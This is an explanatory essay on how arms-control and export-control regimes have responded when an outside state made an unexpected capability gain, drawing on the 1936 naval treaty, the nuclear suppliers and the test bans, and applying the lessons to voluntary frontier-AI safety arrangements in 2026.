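# How governance regimes respond when a developer outside the main agreements makes a sudden capability gain

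## What counts as an informal regime, an outsider and a sudden gain

Governments that want to slow the spread of a dangerous technology can write a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it under international law. In an informal regime, members agree on shared rules without a binding treaty, and each applies them through its own laws or policies. Informal regimes govern much of the world's trade in nuclear equipment, missile parts and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Since 2023, AI companies and, more recently, some governments have set up looser arrangements for the most advanced AI models.

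Such rules cover only those who join, so a state or company outside them can go on developing the restrained technology, and sometimes gets much further than the members expected. The members must then decide whether to cut the outsider off, negotiate with it, or give up some of their own restraint to keep pace. Naval powers prepared for this problem in the 1930s, and nuclear exporters have faced it several times since the 1970s. It arose in AI with the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in 2026. The responses of earlier regimes are some guide to what would happen if the leading AI developers agreed to common limits and an outside developer caught up with them.

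### How an informal supplier regime works

Four informal regimes control exports of weapons-related goods today. Sood (2018), in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, gives the origins of each:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1975, covers nuclear material, equipment and technology.
- The Australia Group, from 1985, covers the chemicals and equipment for making chemical weapons and, since its early years, biological ones.
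- The Missile Technology Control Regime, from 1987, covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the parts for them.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1995, covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. It replaced the committee through which Western states had restricted sales to Communist countries during the Cold War.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most useful of these as a model because its members have published a detailed account of how it runs. It has 48 member governments and grew out of meetings that followed India's 1974 nuclear test. Nuclear exporters had already chosen an informal arrangement in 1971, when they formed the Zangger Committee to work out what the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, required of sellers. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies'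 *Export controls* (2026), the committee decided that its decisions would not legally bind its members.

The members first agree on guidelines, the conditions a buyer must meet before any of them sells to it. The group sets out the current version in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. For goods made specially for nuclear use, the buyer's government must give formal assurances of peaceful use, protect the goods physically, and not pass on the most sensitive ones without the seller's consent. Unless the buyer is one of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, it must also accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all nuclear material in the country, not only what it imports. Sales of equipment for enriching uranium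 or reprocessing spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs, carry further conditions, such as a stricter inspection agreement, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

Exporters need to know which goods these conditions cover, so the members keep two common lists. The trigger list contains items designed for nuclear use, and is so named because selling one triggers the requirement for inspection. The dual-use list contains items that also have ordinary industrial uses. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, before adding a dual-use item members ask whether anyone seeking a bomb has tried to buy it, whether they can control it, and whether control would be worth the trouble. The list is therefore partly a record of what earlier weapons programmes bought. Since 2004 members have also agreed to require a licence for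 unlisted goods that a buyer may intend for a nuclear explosive.

Every change to the guidelines or the lists needs consensus, so a single government can hold up a common response to an outsider's gain, even if the other 47 think it is urgent. Sood, a former Indian ambassador who writes from the perspective of a country the group was aimed at, observes that consensus has become harder to reach as membership has grown. The full group meets once a year and has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the documents.

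The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules take effect only through national licensing, and the group itself neither approves nor blocks sales. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that three U.S. agencies share the licensing work, with the Department of Commerce responsible for dual-use goods. An exporter who ignores the licensing rules therefore breaks domestic law, while a government that licenses a sale against the guidelines breaks only a promise to the other members.

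This means that if one government refuses a sale, a company in another member country could take the order. Members partly close this gap by notifying each other when they refuse a licence for dual-use goods. No other member should then approve such a sale without first consulting the government that refused, a rule the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the "no undercut" policy. The rule does not give the refusing government a veto, and it does not cover suppliers outside the group. Refusals are also rare, and by the group's own account almost all of them have concerned states with nuclear programmes that inspectors do not cover.

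### Who is an outsider

An outsider is a state or company that a given arrangement does not bind. A country can be inside one arrangement and outside another. Iraq in the 1980s was a party to the NPT, so it was legally bound not to build nuclear weapons, but it had no seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and no say over its export rules.

Some outsiders have refused to join. India was the lead co-sponsor of the 1965 United Nations resolution that called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it stayed out of the treaty that emerged. According to Sood, Indian officials objected that the treaty legitimised the arsenals of five states without meaningfully obliging them to disarm. Other outsiders were not invited. Seven governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group and seven founded the missile regime, and India was not among them. India regarded both as attempts to deny technology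 to developing countries. The suppliers acknowledge that states outside the group have complained about requirements made without their participation.

Whether an outside government refused the terms or was never asked probably affects what the members can do later. A government that refused has usually explained why, and repeating the offer will probably not change its mind. A government that was never asked might accept, although it may also feel little obligation to follow rules that others wrote with it in mind.

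### What makes a gain sudden

A sudden gain is a capability, however modest, that the members did not expect the outsider to have yet. A large advance that they expected does not count.

The capability may be new, as when a country explodes its first nuclear device, or it may be old and newly discovered, in which case the sudden change is in what other governments know. Iraq is the clearest case of discovery. After the Gulf War of 1991, other governments learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had bought dual-use goods that were not on any list at the time and used them to build items that were.

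The two situations call for different responses. A discovery tends to show the members how the outsider got around their rules, so they can close that route. A real jump may not have depended on the members' goods, in which case better export rules would not have prevented it. Many cases are a mix of the two, since a test or product launch reveals in one day what may have taken years of quiet work.

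### Response time, content and durability

Three measures make it possible to compare cases as different as battleships and chatbots. One is response time, the time from the gain becoming known to a given step by the members. The steps are the first statement, the first national measure and the first common rule. They need separate dates because some are much harder than others. A minister can issue a statement within hours, but a common rule has to wait for the slowest member.

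The Australia Group shows how the measure works and where it is imprecise. In the early 1980s it emerged that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. In 1985 fifteen Western governments met in Brussels to draw up a common list of chemicals to control. This first common step came within a few years, but the starting date is vague, and an intelligence service may know of a gain long before the public does. The missile regime has more precise dates, but only for the negotiations. The G7 governments began talks in 1983 and launched the regime in 1987.

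Durability is how long a response stays in force and is free of exemptions or reversals in practice. A rule can remain formally in force while the regime's members lose interest in it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, for example, remained in place from 1978 to 1991, although the group was inactive during those years.

Content is what the members actually did, and here the responses fall into five kinds. One case can involve several of them.

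Members can deny supplies to the outsider through supplier controls, which are rules that makers of key equipment, materials or technology use to limit who may buy them. India lost its international cooperation projects in this way after 1974, and American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are a current example. The method works only if the outsider needs something it cannot easily make or buy elsewhere.

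Members can also tighten their own rules. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the suppliers adopted the dual-use list and made full-scope safeguards a general condition of sale. Unlike denial, which targets a particular outsider, these rules changed how the members dealt with a whole class of buyers.

Members can also do the opposite and loosen their own restraint to avoid falling behind. Some arrangements provide for this in advance. An escalator clause in a treaty, such as the one in the 1936 naval treaty, lets members exceed the agreed limits if a non-member exceeds them. Similarly, a competitor clause in an AI company's safety policy lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without one.

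Members can bring the outsider in, either as a full member or on special terms. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. India has not joined, but in 2008 the members allowed civil nuclear trade with it in return for commitments on inspection, export controls and nuclear testing.

Finally, members can do nothing, or only repeat the existing rules. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the suppliers met in October, discussed the impact and reaffirmed their guidelines. Such inaction is not always negligent. The 1992 condition already ruled out most nuclear sales to both countries, so the suppliers had fewer left to block.

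### AI arrangements in late 2026

Four voluntary arrangements among AI developers are in place, and they overlap a good deal. The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish policies on the risks they would treat as intolerable. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* credits the Seoul meeting and an earlier one at Bletchley Park with getting large companies to commit to testing with government safety institutes, but argues that governments should have made the promises compulsory.

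The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). Its signers promise four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee overseeing all of it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage that leaves room for turning the steps into law later.

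The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9 and is the only one of the four that governments and companies signed together as an international declaration. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to have a way of shutting their systems down. None of these commitments is binding, and in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, says that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

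| Arrangement | Inside | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | As of 2024: xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies at signing, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | At signing: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
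| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, AMD, Palantir, all Chinese developers |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia; four civil-society groups | The US and Chinese governments; Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, all Chinese developers |

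The Paris list comes from the Canadian Prime Minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News also counts Japan as an endorser, but ABC Color lists it only as an attendee, along with the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Attendance did not mean signing at the White House either. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were both in the room but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

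Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all four arrangements. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models produced the two recent surprises, are in none of them. Chinese companies seem not to have been invited to join the White House Accord, rather than to have refused. The signers were all American companies, and Trump used the occasion to describe AI as a contest with China that would have one winner. The Paris Call, however, remains open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so a Chinese developer could still add its name.

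These arrangements lack most of the features of a supplier regime. The signers make promises about their own models, but they have no common list of goods to withhold, no system for telling each other about refused customers, and no agreed response if an outsider catches up. The closest equivalent in AI to a trigger list is the list of restricted chips that the US government administers separately from all four arrangements.

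## The 1936 naval treaty and its clause for ships built by non-members

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited the size of its members' warships, and one article set out what they could do if a non-member built bigger ones. Today's AI arrangements lack an agreed response to an outsider that catches up. In 1938, shipbuilding by Japan, a non-member, led the members to use the article. Unlike the supplier regimes, the treaty was legally binding, but it did not bind Japan.

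### How the treaty came about

Two earlier treaties, signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, had limited the size of the largest navies, and both were about to expire. The Washington treaty allowed Japan 60% of the battleship strength of Britain or the United States. Japanese planners calculated that they needed 70% to win a war in their home waters, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). At talks in London in December 1935, Japan wanted the same upper limit as the other two. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan withdrew on January 15, 1936.

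Five days later, President Roosevelt still wanted a treaty and asked for one with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded the limits, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, the State Department's summary of its correspondence. The 1930 treaty already had an escalator clause, which Britain invoked in July 1936 because Germany was rebuilding its navy.

Britain, the United States and France signed the treaty on March 25, 1936. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, declined. Without Japan, the signatories gave up on capping the total size of fleets and limited only individual ships, which diplomats called "qualitative" limitation. The text reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limited battleships to 35,000 tons, not counting fuel, and their guns to 14 inches. Members had to send each other their building programmes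 every year, and details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942. In July 1937 Britain made parallel agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, so the same size limits soon covered most of the large navies except Japan's.

### The gun limit and the escalator clause

The treaty had two provisions that depended on what outsiders did, and they worked differently.

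The first provision concerned only guns. The 14-inch limit held only if every party to the Washington treaty agreed to it by April 1, 1937. Otherwise the maximum went back to 16 inches. No member had to give notice or show that anyone had built anything for this to happen.

Britain tried hard to get that promise. In January 1937, Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, wrote in instructions to his ambassador in Tokyo that Britain was about to tell Japan that all the other main naval powers had accepted 14-inch guns, and that Japan must decide whether to be the only one opposed (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The change hurt members unequally. Britain had already laid down two battleships designed for 14-inch guns and went on to build five, while the United States could switch its new ships to 16-inch guns. The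 tonnage limit stayed at 35,000, although the naval-history site Navy General Board points out that some histories confuse the two provisions.

The second provision, Article 25, was the escalator clause proper. It applied if a ship beyond the limits was "authorised, constructed or acquired by a Power not a party to the present Treaty". Each member could then depart from the limits "if, and to the extent to which, he considers such departures necessary" for national security. It had to follow three steps:

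1. The member notifies the others, stating exactly how it wants to depart from the limits and why.
2. All the members consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum.
3. Three months after the first notice, every member may depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, unless they have agreed otherwise.

The word "authorised" allowed members to respond years before an outsider's ship was ready to fight. But the article named nobody to establish whether an outsider had authorised such a ship, and Japan did not have to tell the members. A separate clause, Article 26, covered other changes of circumstances and required no such finding. It allowed a member to change its building programme for the current year, but did not release it from the size limits.

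### Suspicion, refusal and departure

Japan had in fact begun building ships that far exceeded the treaty's limits. It laid down the battleship Yamato at Kure in November 1937 and her sister ship Musashi at Nagasaki the following March. They were the largest battleships ever built, each displacing about 64,000 tons by the treaty's measure and carrying nine 18.1-inch guns. The Japanese navy kept their size and guns secret.

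The members had only rumours about the size of Japan's new ships. A question in the British Parliament in February 1938 gave their size as 43,000 tons, and Time reported 46,000. The Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, spoke in Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" (Hansard, 1938). On February 5 Britain, France and the United States each asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. If Japan did not give them, the three governments would resume their freedom of action.

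Japan refused on February 12, eight days before the deadline. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, a press report from that week, Japan called it unfair to be held to a treaty it had not signed. It would discuss limits on the total size of fleets, but argued that without such limits, exchanging information about individual ships would not bring disarmament. It also rejected the inference that a government which kept its plans secret must be building outsized ships.

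This last objection had some force. Japanese naval officials said that a weaker navy needed secrecy, which would have been a reason to refuse even if all its ships were within the limits. France told its partners on March 1 that it could not confirm that Japan was building ships over the limits. A week later Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that a non-member had broken the limits, and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection".

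The US government was divided. The Navy wanted to use Article 25 and act alone, so that no agreement with other countries would restrict it. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought that the United States could not certify what Japan had built and should use Article 26. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that Davis also wanted to move together with Britain, partly because he thought Americans should not be the first to destroy a kind of arms limitation they had created.

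Later in March the Americans gave way on the choice of article and found wording to deal with the missing evidence. Hull proposed a draft in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* under which Japan's refusal to give information "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. The British notice used much the same reasoning. The members thus treated Japan's refusal as the proof that the clause required.

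Britain and Japan also discussed privately how to avoid the step. According to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office what assurances would be enough. British officials suggested a statement that Japan was not building and did not intend to build beyond the limits, with maximum figures for tonnage and guns, which need not be published. They were not hopeful, and thought it best to give notice at once and use the three months for any further talks. In May Britain was still seeking a gesture from Tokyo, without result.

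### Three members, three positions

Britain and the United States gave notice on March 31, 1938, less than eight weeks after their first request to Japan. The British notice covered battleship tonnage, and the American one also covered battleship guns. France did not give notice, and its foreign minister declared in *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador* that France would keep to the 1936 limits "as long as no continental European power for its part deviates therefrom".

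France's navy minister compared the French fleet with the Italian and German fleets rather than the Japanese one. French diplomats feared that if Britain and the United States abandoned the limit, Italy and Germany would build bigger ships too. France therefore wanted a new limit set as low as possible and published soon.

In March, Hull had written that the United States had "no intention whatsoever of fixing an upper limit" on the size of battleships or their guns during the life of the treaty. Britain's position was between the two. At the first formal consultation on April 12, British officials argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. They also wanted a limit because their agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged them to announce a definite programme, and the House of Commons was pressing for one. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United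 Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that Admiral Lord Chatfield, who presided, reminded the Americans that the wording of Article 25 was their own.

On May 3 Hull said that the United States could accept a limit of 45,000 tons and would keep the 16-inch limit on guns, but would go no lower on tonnage. When Britain pressed for a smaller figure, Hull replied that 45,000 came from a "careful study of our needs" and that the only alternative was complete freedom for everyone. He credited the British arguments with persuading the United States to accept any limit at all.

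On June 30, 1938, the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so the three-month period had ended the day before. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted. He said Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain that day, and the Soviet Union did so on July 6.

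### Whether the clause kept the agreement alive

The treaty system survived the use of the escalator clause, although the British had warned Japan in January 1937 that using it would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". No member left, and the duty to exchange information continued. The departure from the limits affected only battleship tonnage, although Article 25 would also have allowed members to exceed the limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines. France was still building 35,000-ton ships in July, and Italy, which had refused to sign in 1936, joined the revised arrangement in December 1938, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

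The treaty's consultation requirement was probably a major reason for this outcome. Without it, the US Navy's preference for acting alone might well have prevailed, especially as Hull had initially ruled out a new limit. He changed his position within about seven weeks, during the required talks.

Still, the new limit barely restrained the United States, since it was based on what the US Navy said it needed. The four Iowa-class battleships the country later built were designed to 45,000 tons. The limit mattered more in Europe, where it set a common ceiling for Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union. The lower British and French figures were voluntary.

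The members also did not match the Japanese ships that had led them to depart from the 35,000-ton limit. They were right that Japan had exceeded that limit, but the highest reported figure was more than a quarter too low. Yamato exceeded even the new limit by some 19,000 tons, and her guns were about two inches larger in calibre than any the members allowed themselves. If the Americans had known this in 1938, they would have had a much stronger case for refusing any limit, so the members' ignorance of Japan's real capability may have helped to keep the agreement together.

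The clause had no visible effect on Japan. Japanese naval circles told the press in April that Japan would be compelled to build bigger ships if the others did, but both of its oversized battleships were already under construction. Britain and the United States were therefore responding to a breach that had already happened, and they could not have reversed it by holding back.

Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the period, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, before anyone had used the 1938 procedure. That is fair if the purpose was to restrain the three largest navies together, because one of them had left. But the clause let the remaining members replace a limit that two of them would no longer accept with one that all three signed. It is unknown how long the new limit would have lasted, because war broke out in Europe in September 1939, and a separate article allowed members at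 war to suspend their obligations, as Canada did that year. By then the 45,000-ton limit had been in force for fourteen months, and no member had completed a battleship that made use of it.

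## Nuclear tests by France in 1960 and China in 1964

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, they had no agreement on what they could do about an outsider's tests, unlike the naval powers, which had agreed in advance what they could do about an outsider's ships. The three were then the only countries that had tested nuclear weapons, and France was preparing to become the fourth. Five years later they wrote a treaty against most kinds of test. This time they included a right to withdraw, and the outsider that worried the Americans was China.

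### Three separate promises

The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003). Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing.

President Eisenhower replied in August 1958 that if the other nuclear powers would negotiate a ban with inspections, the United States would withhold its own tests for a year from the start of talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). Britain made the same promise. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through some last tests, and the talks opened in Geneva on October 31.

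The Soviet Union then exploded two more devices in the first four days and stopped. The United States said it would keep its promise anyway if there were no more Soviet tests, according to a chronology that Australia's prime minister gave his parliament (Menzies (1961), in *Nuclear Test*).

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States never set out their testing pause in a common text, and their promises came to differ. In August 1959 Britain said it would not test while useful talks continued at Geneva. The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported that the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. In December Eisenhower announced that the American promise would lapse at the end of the year, after which the United States would be free to test but would give notice first.

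The American and British conditions did not mention France. It was unclear whether the Soviet condition covered France, which was a Western power but had no earlier tests to "resume". The same Soviet statement offered a permanent ban only to the American and British governments, which suggests that Moscow meant those two. French officials replied the next day that France did not consider itself bound, according to Papers Past's *French Bomb*.

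### France tests and the pause continues

In July 1958, a month before Eisenhower's offer, France set the date of its first test. On February 13, 1960, it exploded a device of 60 to 70 kilotons in the Algerian Sahara, according to Atomic Archive, and by late April 1961 it had carried out three more tests. The United Nations General Assembly had called on France to cancel the first test three months before it took place, so the gain was not strictly sudden, and the three powers had plenty of time to agree on a response.

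The three powers negotiating a test ban at Geneva did not agree on a response to France, because France was an ally of two of them. The United States voted against the United Nations resolution asking France not to test. In *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959), an aide suggested Eisenhower answer that the United States could best serve the resolution's purpose by working for success at Geneva. When fallout reached Nigeria, then still under British rule, Britain defended the safety of the French test, according to *Britain's Safety Arguments*, a history of the episode.

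None of the three went back to testing. Their positions on a permanent ban moved closer that spring, until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1 and the planned summit in Paris failed. When the Soviet Union threatened in July 1960 to resume testing, it cited American plans for underground research explosions. After the fourth French test, in April 1961, Moscow Radio protested, but the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention it.

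The Soviet Union took a harder line three weeks later, on May 15, when its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened to leave the talks and resume testing if France or any other NATO country tested again. He said Britain and the United States had encouraged the French tests and received the data, which both governments denied (The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961)). If he was right, the Western members were using an ally to get around their own pause in testing, and France was hardly an outsider.

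### Why the Soviet Union resumed testing

On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a device on September 1. Time reported that the Soviet Union mainly blamed the French tests and West Germany's rearmament. France had not tested since April, so it had not violated the limit Tsarapkin set in May.

A week after the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, US intelligence agencies assessed its reasons in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) and did not list France among them. They thought the Soviet military wanted tests for several purposes, most urgently for missile defence. Moscow had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame, but by July or August it saw that this would not happen. Meanwhile the West was standing firm over Berlin, where the Soviet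 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to end the Western presence on its existing terms. The agencies believed that this settled the timing and that the decision probably came in late July, after many months of preparation at the test site.

Other evidence from 1961 also suggests that the Soviet Union decided to resume testing well before it announced the decision. Menzies argued that four Soviet explosions within six days showed long advance preparation, and recalled Khrushchev saying in October 1960 that suspending tests was becoming less important. Time judged that Khrushchev had decided against a test-ban treaty at least six months before the announcement, which would place the decision before Tsarapkin's threat over France.

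These are Western sources, and American officials had little incentive to blame an ally's tests for the breakdown. Khrushchev's own explanation is harder to dismiss. According to Time, he told two visiting left-wing British politicians that he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany.

The French tests were therefore mostly a pretext, though the Soviet grievance was probably real. Soviet negotiators raised France repeatedly in the confidential talks of 1963, when they had no public audience to impress. The tests also gave Moscow a public excuse it would otherwise have lacked, and the loose wording of its 1959 promise made that excuse easier to use.

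The White House learned through intelligence that the Soviet Union was about to announce it would resume testing, and it issued a statement about two hours after the broadcast, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. On September 3 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that would require no new inspections. Two days later, after two more Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground tests, and the first took place on September 15. The United States had refrained from testing for eighteen months after the first test by France, an outsider, but it resumed within sixteen days of the announcement by the Soviet Union, a member.

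### A withdrawal clause with China in mind

Kennedy's advisers wanted a test ban partly to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, or at least to isolate it if it went ahead. The CIA noted in 1961 that Moscow used the moratorium as one of its arguments for refusing to help China's nuclear programme. According to Burr and Montford, the advisers also considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against China if a treaty did not work.

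The three powers met in Moscow in July 1963. Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection on Soviet soil, which ruled out a ban on underground tests because the Americans did not trust remote instruments to detect them. That left a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Each side worried about an outsider that was, at least formally, the other's ally. The Soviet draft named France. Khrushchev agreed to remove the name but reserved the right to return to the subject if France stayed out. When the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where China was (Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). Two days later the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, said that both reservations were bound to become public, and that a clause limiting the right to withdraw would look better than leaving that right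 unstated.

The Americans insisted on such a clause, mainly because the Senate would demand it, and gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in return. The two sides then disagreed over how narrow it should be:

- The Soviet draft allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances". Washington objected that any party could then cancel the treaty at 90 days' notice for any reason. George Ball, the under secretary of state, added that the Soviet Union had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*).
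- The Americans wanted the right to apply only after a nuclear explosion in one of the three banned environments, and only for a limited time afterwards. Harriman pointed out that the explosion could be the work of "anyone outside the three".
- The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not want the treaty to point at a possible violator. He preferred broader words that would cover an explosion, and said that everyone would understand what they referred to (U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*).

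They compromised by changing the English translation but not the Russian text. Hansard (1963) records that a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty" have jeopardised its country's supreme interest. It must give three months' notice.

Under the naval escalator clause, a power could exceed one limit and keep the rest of the treaty, but a party to the test ban could only stay or leave. It could leave without consulting the others first. It also did not have to show that an outsider had done anything, because it alone decided whether to leave. Showing this had been the main difficulty in 1938.

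Kennedy decided on July 23 that the United States would not use the withdrawal clause just because China refused to sign, but would reconsider if China seemed about to test (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*). Gromyko had similarly said the day before that his government would re-examine its position if France stayed out and went on testing. The three governments signed the treaty on August 5, and it came into force in October. France and China did not sign.

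### China tests and nobody leaves

China exploded its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964, at Lop Nor in its western desert. Kennedy had wanted to be able to reconsider the Limited Test Ban Treaty if China tested, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not give notice of withdrawal.

The US government expected China's 1964 test. Satellites had photographed the site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly in late September that China might test soon. A month before the explosion, President Johnson's senior advisers had considered attacking the Chinese installations and decided that they would rather let the test go ahead than strike without provocation. They were willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. The main surprise was that China had used enriched uranium. Analysts had expected plutonium, and they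 found from the debris that China had made more progress with enrichment than they had realised.

The treaty's members also gave up little. They could keep testing underground, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made such tests routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted it only on condition that the country continued underground testing at full strength and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Neither superpower needed atmospheric tests to stay far ahead of China, which had carried out one successful explosion. On the day of China's test, Johnson said its military significance should not be overestimated and repeated American commitments to defend allies in Asia.

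Leaving the treaty would also have undone one of its purposes. Harriman had reported in July 1963 that Khrushchev, unable to persuade China to join, wanted to isolate it as much as possible by getting as many countries as he could to sign (Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*). More than a hundred had signed by the time China tested. If the United States or the Soviet Union had withdrawn, it would have taken the blame.

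Politics may also have limited the response to China's test, though it is hard to say how much. Soviet leaders had removed Khrushchev two days before the test, Britain had voted out its government the day before it, and Johnson was campaigning for an election in early November. None of the three governments had much reason to start a quarrel over the test ban.

No party has ever withdrawn from the treaty, despite many more provocations. France moved its tests to the Pacific, where it resumed atmospheric explosions in 1966 and continued until 1974. China continued until 1980. The Soviet Union never acted on its reservation about France. American and Soviet underground tests also sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, and the two governments dealt with possible breaches quietly, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

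### The Gilpatric Committee

The Chinese test changed the discussion in Washington about which country would acquire nuclear weapons next. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, was the obvious candidate, and officials also worried about Japan, Israel and West Germany. Within about three weeks of the test, Johnson appointed a committee from outside government, led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its members included Allen Dulles, a former CIA director, and Arthur Dean, who had negotiated for Kennedy at Geneva.

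The committee compared four courses of action. The most permissive was for the United States to accept that some friendly countries might arm themselves, perhaps as a counterweight to China. The strictest was to put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of most other foreign-policy aims, and to limit the American arsenal to make the demand on other countries credible. The two options in between were to continue the existing efforts or to step them up.

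The permissive course had serious defenders, including Rusk, who told the committee that he could imagine circumstances in which Japan or India should have nuclear weapons, and questioned whether the United States should always be the one to confront China with them. But the committee feared that each new nuclear power would give its neighbours a reason to follow, and that Washington could not choose where the spread stopped.

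Its report, which Johnson received on January 21, 1965, unanimously called for a much stronger effort. It recommended a non-proliferation treaty, a complete test ban, nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, pressure on individual countries, and limits on American and Soviet strategic weapons.

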